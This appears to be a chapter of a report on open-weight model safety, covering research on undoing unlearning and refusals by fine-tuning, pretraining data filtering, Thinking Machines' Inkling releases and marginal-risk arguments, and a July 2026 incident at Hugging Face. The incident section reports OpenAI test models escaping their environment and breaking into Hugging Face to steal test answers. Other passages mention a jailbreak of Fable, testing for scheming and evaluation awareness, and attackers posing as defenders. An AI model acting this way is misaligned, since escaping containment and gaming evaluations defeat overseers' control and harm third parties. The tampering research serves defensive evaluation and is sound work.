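### Unlearning and how testers undo it

Unlearning should do better than refusal training, because it is meant to lower accuracy as well as compliance. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. They then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

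Each method's rating reflects how much hazardous knowledge it removed and how much general ability the model lost. The rating is [(*H* − *h*) − (*G* − *g*)] ÷ (*H* − 0.25), where *H* is the original model's score on WMDP's biology questions, *G* is its general score, and *h* and *g* are the same scores after unlearning. Guessing scores 0.25, so a perfect method gets 1. Representation rerouting, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, had the highest rating. It cut the hazardous score from 0.70 to 0.26 and the general score by only about 0.01, so its rating was (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96.

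The table compares the original model with four of the unlearned ones. The middle columns show accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, and the last shows a conversation quality score, which falls when a model stops writing sensibly.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
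| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect when tested only with prompts, but most of the knowledge came back after tampering. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning, each one adjustment of the weights using a small batch of examples, were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. Only TAR kept the score low after tampering, but its model could barely hold a conversation.

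An attacker doesn't necessarily need hazardous text to restore unlearned knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Since unrelated examples wouldn't teach the model the removed knowledge, it was probably still in the weights.

### Training a model that never learned

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the alternative of filtering the data before training. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They cite earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities underneath. An attacker then only has to disturb the wrapper, whereas if the model never learned the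 material, the attacker has to find it and teach it to the model.

Their filter works in two stages because running a language model over hundreds of millions of documents would take too much computation. In the first stage, a simple program searches each training document for technical terms, which they extracted with Llama 3.3 70B from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passes the filter, and more than 90% do. In the second stage, a small text classifier labels each remaining document as either about the hazardous subject or about something else, such as ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

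O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The last 50 billion came from a final phase with more instructional and specialised text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless, so the filter removed only 4.96% of documents in that phase.

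O'Brien and colleagues also had to make sure they were measuring knowledge. A model that always chooses the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test in the cloze format, which hides the options.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze version of the test. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

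### Ten thousand steps of further training

In their main test of whether the ignorance lasted, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the scientific documents about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They repeated the attack four times, using two ways of updating the weights. They compared the filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, used either alone or with extra training against disturbances to the model's internal activity.

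The filtered models resisted this training much better than the others. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over existing methods, and say they used more training steps and more distinct examples than any comparable study they reviewed. The filtered models did less well when attackers directly altered their internal activity while they answered multiple-choice questions. The same attack failed on the cloze questions, so it may have improved the models' guessing without giving them any knowledge of biology.

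Harmless fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence that filtering and suppression work differently. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on general text unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' hazardous knowledge stayed the same. So a company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is unlikely to restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

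O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, using documents written by another AI model. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Deep Ignorance released its models on Hugging Face, including the unfiltered one and versions that combine filtering with circuit breaking, along with the training data and the code for filtering and evaluation. As a precaution, it withheld its "dataset of filtered pretraining data". The unfiltered model is especially useful to outsiders because it has the same design and amount of training as the filtered ones, so anyone can attack both and see how much difference the filter makes.

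### Information the user supplies

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Anyone running the model could supply such material by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search tool.

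Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes hazardous text, whatever its source. Models with both protections resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with supplying the text in the prompt, all the defences failed.

How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on what the attacker is missing. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model, so the model may add little. That is convincing when the attacker needs a simple fact, but less so when a novice has the right papers and can't understand them. A model might explain the papers, compare them or work out why an experiment failed. But a model without background knowledge may be bad at choosing what to search for, as human non-experts are. Casper and colleagues say that,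 to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested this in large models.

### Which subjects a filter can remove

Filtering has not worked for every kind of harm. Other researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one such set of models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model can pick up those tendencies from almost any text, and it may need to see bad behaviour in training to recognise and avoid it.

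Casper and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider set of studies. Filtering seems to last when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer that filtered out everything about software flaws would also make its model worse at fixing them.

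Filtering has a similar drawback in biology. The strong filter removed about one document in twelve, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this may affect the model in ways that standard tests miss. A general chatbot could probably do without most of that text, but losing it could leave a model meant for virologists unable to help them.

The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case study as finding that the company's filter for hazardous biology was ineffective. The study's scores fit this reading, since the released gpt-oss-120b did about as well as R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking on practical laboratory know-how.

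This contradicts Deep Ignorance less directly than it seems to. OpenAI may have removed less text, and its tests covered practical know-how and troubleshooting as well as facts. The model was also far larger, and larger models may learn more from whatever the filter misses. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter probably matter a lot, but say that developers rarely report how much data they removed or how much computation they used for filtering. Outsiders can measure what gpt-oss knows, but they have no unfiltered version to compare it with, so they can't tell how much more it would have known without the filter.

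### How tests overstate durability

Whether a safeguard survives a given number of training steps depends heavily on who does the training. Qi, Wei and colleagues showed this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) by retesting two of the most promising defences of the time, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers, who introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), had tested it against 28 attackers and claimed it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

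Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks almost unchanged. For RepNoise, they only shuffled the training examples, which the original code had not done, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR had the same weakness. The protected model began at about 25% on the hazardous biology questions, no better than guessing, but the most successful run of each of the three attacks they repeated raised its score above 60%.

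The developers' reported numbers were within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so the original results were probably genuine, but they were a poor guide to the worst case. An attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the most harmful model, so the result of a single run, or the average of several, is misleading.

Standard training software and minor adjustments to the training settings both broke the defences more reliably than the developers' own code did. The first public version of TAR failed without any further training. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, its score rose from about 25% to more than 45%.

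TAR's developers then found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities, and released a corrected version. That version passed the chat-format test, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions. It scored 4.8% on school arithmetic problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and was more likely to answer other kinds of harmful question. A test of hazardous knowledge alone would not have revealed any of these problems.

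Qi and colleagues recommend that developers say exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand. They compare this to how safes are rated. One standard rating certifies that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a specified set of common tools. A buyer can use that information, but would learn very little from the label "tamper-resistant" if it didn't specify the tools and the time.

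Since then, defences have continued to hold up much less well in independent tests than in their developers' own. Casper and colleagues note that developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best methods applied after the main training last only several hundred steps.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a public toolkit meant to make these tests more consistent. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 different settings and kept the most harmful result. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that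 agrees to everything isn't much use to an attacker if tampering has destroyed its abilities.

Every model failed against at least one attack. The most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a fully compliant, specific and convincing harmful answer. This is strong evidence against relying on refusals, even reinforced ones. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because Hossain and colleagues focused on whether models refuse, although their toolkit can also test models that lack the harmful knowledge.

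Counting training steps also leaves out attacks that involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a conference paper, argues that people who host a model can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than retraining it would take. The Deep Ignorance results support this, since the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning but could still use a hazardous document placed in the prompt.

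### Cost and scale

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the whole attack cost about $200, which would deter almost nobody with a serious plan.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. Building the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material may be harder to collect than these fairly harmless substitutes. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help.

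This may be too optimistic. The filter removed text from data that was already public, so an attacker could build a similar filter and keep what it catches. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the 500-billion-token main phase. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the attack used. Most of the removed documents were probably harmless, but Deep Ignorance doesn't show what would happen if someone trained the model on all of them. That would cost far more than $200, but far less than training a new model from scratch.

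It is also unclear how the result carries over to larger models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, whereas Llama-3.1 405B scores about 85%. They also skipped the training that turns a model into a chatbot or agent. A more capable model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that get past a filter, or work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text. It might also need fewer training steps to learn the subject, although each step would take more compute.

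The forum post calls this relationship between size and durability a strategic crux, and its author knew of no rigorous study of it. For refusals, the Safety Gap Toolkit's results are already discouraging, because fine-tuning removed refusals at 405 billion parameters as well as at one billion. The 2026 tests of models with added defences provide little evidence about filtering in large models. All five defended models in TamperBench's main set have eight billion parameters, and the three in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* have between one and nine billion.

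Filtering training data is still the best-supported way to make an open-weight model harder to misuse for biology, mainly because the other methods have done so badly. It also takes more planning. A developer can add refusals or a guard model, and run an adversarial fine-tuning test, in the last weeks before a release. But if that test shows that the model has too much dangerous knowledge, filtering the data then means retraining the model from scratch.

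## Thinking Machines' Inkling: comparing a model with those already public

A developer whose model lacks durable safeguards can still argue for publishing it on the grounds that people can already download models that are just as dangerous. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, made this argument in July 2026 for its first two open-weight models. It released Inkling on July 15 and the smaller Inkling-Small on July 30, both under the Apache 2.0 licence.

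Inkling accepts text, images and audio. It has 975 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them at a time. Thinking Machines offers it mainly as a base for others to fine-tune, and acknowledges in its launch post, *Inkling* (2026), that the model "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that Inkling-Small was taking longer because the company had not finished testing it.

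### How Thinking Machines tested the models

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published just after both releases, describes the company's own tests, tests by outsiders, and a fine-tuning study.

The company's own tests had three tracks. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, including harmful requests to models that were using software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

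Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

- **Scale AI** tried to get the model to break the company's rules for its behaviour.
- **Handshake AI** tested how it treated vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- **FAR.AI**, which built the Safety Gap Toolkit, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
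- **Apollo Research** looked for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge), sabotage and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

These four testers evaluated Inkling before its weights were released, so bad results could still have kept it private. That is an advantage over the case of DeepSeek-R1, where CAISI published its findings eight months after the weights came out.

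For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran its tests of dangerous abilities. It does not mention giving them extra training in biology or hacking, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The difference may not matter much, since the extra training added little to gpt-oss's scores, but Inkling might have responded differently.

Thinking Machines concluded that the altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

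### The missing numbers

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) give safety scores for only two tests, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. FORTRESS has an adversarial score, for resisting harmful requests worded to get past refusals, and a benign score, for answering harmless requests. StrongREJECT also measures how well a model refuses harmful requests. Higher is better in every column.

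| Model | FORTRESS adversarial | FORTRESS benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

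Inkling resists more adversarial requests than most of the open models and answers nearly all harmless requests, whereas Claude Fable 5 answers only about half of the harmless ones. StrongREJECT barely distinguishes the models, because every model in the two cards scores between 97.4% and 99.8%.

These scores all measure refusals, which Thinking Machines says nobody should treat as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model. The post and the cards give no scores for the tests that mattered for the release decision. Thinking Machines gives only its conclusions from the internal tests of weapons knowledge and hacking, the work of all four outside testers, and the tests of the fine-tuned versions. It doesn't say which rival models it used for those comparisons, or how large a difference it would still have called "comparable".

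For one risk, loss of control, Thinking Machines also changed the comparison to "public frontier models" and found Inkling materially below them. A model can be well below the frontier and still be the most capable one that people can download, so this finding alone doesn't show that the release added nothing to the risk.

In his blog post *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs. Meta's CWM report had serious gaps, but it gave each model's score on each test, so readers could judge whether CWM was ahead. An attacker learns far less from a published score than from the test questions.

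Outside testers sometimes publish short findings of their own. In *Scheming research*, for example, Apollo Research says that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness the organisation had seen. Readers learn something specific about the model from this finding, including that its good behaviour in tests may be less reassuring than it looks. Thinking Machines combined the results of its four testers into a single sentence, saying that they found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk or, "where relevant", safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

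Since the weights are public, outsiders can make the comparison themselves by removing the refusals from Inkling and a rival model and running the same tests on both. They would need a lot of hardware for the larger model, and they still couldn't check the company's private results.

### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology. If a model explains how to make a poison but a search engine does so just as well, the explanation is a poor reason to keep the model closed. They found that research at the time was too weak to show how much risk open models added in areas such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. They also thought many disagreements arose because researchers examined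 different parts of the question under different assumptions.

Their framework has six steps. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, summarises them. The table compares the steps with what Thinking Machines published about Inkling.

| Step | What Thinking Machines published |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Broad subjects such as hacking, without describing a particular attacker or attack |
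| Analyse the existing risk without open models | No such analysis; it compares Inkling with existing open models |
| Analyse existing defences without open models | A statement that defenders already face models at or above Inkling's level |
| Give evidence of the marginal risk | A conclusion that the release was unlikely to add material risk |
| Analyse how hard the added risk is to defend against | General plans for helping defenders |
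| State the uncertainty and assumptions | An admission that safety tests are an imperfect proxy for real-world danger, without margins of error |

The argument for releasing Inkling is still fairly strong. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, keeping Inkling private stops almost nobody, and it denies researchers and companies a model they can study and adapt. The published capability scores support this argument indirectly. GLM-5.2, which people could already download, beat Inkling by 82.7% to 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and by 62.1% to 54.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. A model that trails by that much in ordinary programming is probably not ahead in hacking, though the scores are weaker evidence about biology.

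Thinking Machines also says that finding no advance in dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", so it considered whether Inkling's multimodality, ease of customisation or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. This is sensible, because many more people might misuse a model that is cheaper to run, even if it scores no higher than its rivals.

Accessibility matters most for Inkling-Small. Its compressed version runs on one NVIDIA B300, a top-end chip, while the compressed version of Inkling needs four. Yet Inkling-Small scores 40 and Inkling 41 on the version of Artificial Analysis's general index that the model card uses. The increase in access is smaller relative to other developers' models, since DeepSeek V4 Flash also scores 40 and is about the same size as Inkling-Small, with 284 billion parameters against 276 billion.

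There is less evidence on multimodality. MiMo V2.5 is the only rival open model with audio scores in the two cards, so there were few similar models to compare with. Image input might help a novice, who could find it easier to show a model a photograph of a failed experiment than to describe it. Thinking Machines tested whether its models refused harmful images and audio, but it doesn't say whether its tests of dangerous abilities used images or audio.

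It answers the question about access mainly by repeating the comparison, saying that models of similar or greater strength "are already downloadable". That seems correct for Inkling, but it also means that the extra considerations, as published, added little to the comparison.

### How small additions accumulate

Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to two points higher than the best public model on a test of dangerous abilities. If the best public model starts at 30%, the top score could reach 50% after ten releases, even though each release followed the rule. The rule therefore sets no limit on how dangerous public models can become over time. The gpt-oss study had already warned that small advances by different developers could add up in this way.

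Two-point increases are also hard to detect. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three for each of 52 laboratory protocols, so two points is about three questions. If a model answers each question once and gets a quarter right, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 156), or about 3.5 points. With that much uncertainty, a developer could honestly describe a slightly more dangerous model as comparable to its rivals.

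The increases don't have to be small. If one careless developer publishes a model that is 15 points ahead, every other developer can release something just as dangerous and truthfully say that it adds nothing. The baseline can move quickly. Callahan reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that British and American government testers published an assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on July 23, eight days after Inkling's release. They found that its safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive hacking, but Moonshot AI released the weights within days.

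Open releases can also help developers build later ones. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including the older Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. This is an ordinary benefit of openness, but it means a release can raise the baseline partly through the models it helps developers build.

This does not show that releasing Inkling was a mistake. If the company's conclusions are right, Inkling was one of the releases that did not raise the maximum. But using the comparison as a general rule is a problem, because a developer can apply it correctly every time while the total risk keeps rising.

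#### Reviewing the total

Reviewers could instead assess releases cumulatively, comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on a particular date. Kapoor and colleagues' framework lends some support to this approach, because it compares risk with what it would be without open models. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the example would count as part of a 20-point increase.

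It is less clear what a reviewer should do about the tenth release. Blocking it would prevent only the last two points, since the ninth model would still be public. The tenth developer could reasonably complain about being blocked because of nine other companies' decisions. A cumulative review would do the most good early on, when the total is still small and the case for stopping anyone is weakest. It would also need an organization that tracks every developer's releases, probably a government institute.

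#### Setting an absolute limit

Another reply is to set a level of danger that no open model may exceed, whatever else is available. With a limit of 45%, the eighth release in the example would fail at 46%, although it adds only two points. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, takes roughly this approach. It adopts "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It also recommends more cautious triggers for open weights, because monitoring and restricted access reduce some of the risk from a closed model.

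An absolute limit prevents the gradual rise only if developers keep to it. If one company ignored the limit and published a model scoring 60%, the others would have to withhold models that added very little to what was already public. The right limit might also change as defences improve, which is presumably why the framework covers society's resilience as well as a model's capabilities.

Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Their framework also has a moving baseline, because it covers only open models whose risky capabilities approach or match the current frontier. As closed models improve, it could stop covering an open model that is as dangerous as before.

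For Inkling, outsiders can apply neither reply. Both require scores, and Thinking Machines published only the outcome of a comparison.

### Staged release as a proposal

Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It proposes widening access in stages, each time choosing the most open option that the evidence supports.

A release might begin with a small group using the model on the company's machines, then open to the public under monitoring. Early access would let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers could use the model. The company's example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a few trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking skills. Monitored public access would then show how people try to misuse the model while the company can still respond.

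Hosted fine-tuning would come between ordinary hosted access and public weights. Users train the model on their own data, but the weights stay with the company, which can monitor users and cut off their access. Attackers can do more with this than with a chatbot, but vetted defenders can also build specialised tools, as the winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did when they fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in hosted fine-tuning because its Tinker service provides it, but the approach is still safer than publishing the weights.

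Vetted safety researchers would get deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. The company points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. Publishing the weights could be the last stage, but the company says it doesn't have to be.

Thinking Machines acknowledges a tension in the proposal. Defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but widening access also reaches more people who might misuse the model. If access widens slowly, defenders may end up practising on a model that newer ones have surpassed.

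Thinking Machines does not say what evidence should move a model to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. Two companies could therefore follow the same stages and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The proposal also does not define a result that would stop a release. The company promised a more detailed framework covering evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions.

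Thinking Machines' next model, Inkling 2 Small, was an early test of the idea. It launched on November 5, 2026, only on Tinker. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company said it was following the approach in the July post and intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. The company was still citing the July post, which suggests that the detailed framework had not yet appeared.

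The order of events was sensible, since the company could still withdraw the hosted model if the testers found something serious. But a week gives defenders little time to patch anything, and announcing a date before the testing was over suggests that the company expected to pass. (Z.ai also staged the release of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, which a later section covers.)

Inkling 2 Small also makes the marginal-risk argument harder to accept without evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it 31 points on the firm's current index, 18 more than Inkling-Small, and says it would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. Some Chinese open models are still ahead. In Thinking Machines' own results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats it on four of the five coding and research tests that were run on both models. The comparison may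 therefore still favour release, but the gap to the best open models is now much smaller, so readers need the scores on dangerous abilities to know whether it does.

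## The Hugging Face break-in: the argument for open weights

In its comparison for Inkling, Thinking Machines counted only the harm a release might add. Supporters of open weights say that releases also prevent harm, and since July 2026 their main example has been a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

OpenAI had weakened the refusals of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, to test how well they could hack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that the models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

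Hugging Face had described its investigation five days earlier, before it knew whose models were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched. It first tried leading models through their developers' services. The services blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. It says that AI agents did in hours what would usually take days, and that running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company.

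NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to "contain the intrusion", but Hugging Face's disclosure credits the model only with the forensic analysis. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which by Hugging Face's account "refused a large part of that work", though not all of it. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

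Still, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later report in which the company says it used open models, particularly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the instructions the attacker had encrypted.

### The July letter and the alliance

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24. It came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. News reports give different numbers of signatories because companies kept joining. Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 by August 3, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

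The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to threats. They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban and ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

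NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance three days later to develop and share open security tools. It cited the Hugging Face case and asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". By August 4 the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. A working group was drafting guidelines for collecting confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and publishing advice based on them.

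Many of the members' contributions are harnesses, scanners and access controls, which can be useful whether or not a model's weights are public. CrowdStrike's work is a better example of what the weights add. The security company is fine-tuning NVIDIA's small Nemotron Nano model to turn plain-language questions into searches of security logs, and reports 96% accuracy in internal tests.

### Access that nobody can withdraw

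Defenders who rely on a hosted model can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. In June 2026 the US government moved to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because of worries about Chinese access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest. People familiar with the dispute told Axios that it centred on a jailbreak that let Fable write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams often need these to understand and fix flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions could slow patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

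The interruption was temporary for Fable, since Hugging Face could try it in July. But a model that came back later would not have helped a company under attack that week. Nobody can switch off weights that a company has already downloaded. A government could forbid businesses to use them, as US officials were reportedly considering for Chinese models, although law-abiding defenders would be much more likely to obey than attackers.

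### Whether many eyes find faults

Supporters also borrow the argument from open-source software that more people looking at a model will find more of its faults. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert, who works on AI agents at the Linux Foundation, says that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in open models, which also makes it possible to fix them.

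The comparison with software only partly works. A programmer can read source code and spot a mistake, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Researchers mostly find faults by running the model, and they can do some of this testing on a hosted model. With the weights, they can also look inside the model and change it, which gives them more ways to find faults.

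Fixing the fault is harder still. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers publish a patch and most users want to install it. A developer can publish a corrected model too, but an attacker who prefers the old version will keep it. The argument is therefore strongest for faults that hurt the person running the model, such as the vulnerability to agent hijacking that CAISI found in DeepSeek's R1-0528, and weak when the fault is that the model helps with attacks.

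### Would vetted access have served as well?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that loosen their safeguards for security professionals whose identity they have verified. This is a sensible answer to the problem Hugging Face ran into. Investigators and attackers submit similar material, and CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers have recently tricked models by pretending to do defensive work. Loosening safeguards for anyone who offered an explanation would make models easy to misuse, so checking identity helps.

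OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the break-in. Anthropic's programme was already running, but the security practitioner Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting approval a few days after registering. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, so a company that applied after noticing the intruder could easily have received its answer too late. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, sets a two-day target for its basic tier, which covers incident response and malware analysis, but that is still a long wait when the analysis itself takes hours.

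But Hugging Face could have applied months earlier. It advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, and a company could follow that advice with an approved account just as well as with a downloaded model. With approval, Opus would probably have done much more of the work. Some doubt remains, because Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals, and the version of the programme that Anthropic replaced in October did not list Fable as a covered model.

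An approved account would not have given Hugging Face the same privacy. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, so the attacker's logs and any credentials in them would have gone to another company. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the June dispute showed that a government can interrupt access too.

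Vetted access would still be the better option for many smaller organisations. Hugging Face has the hardware and staff to set up a large model during a crisis, while a school or small hospital usually does not. Smaller organisations could rent machines to run the weights, but that would again mean sending their data to an outside provider.

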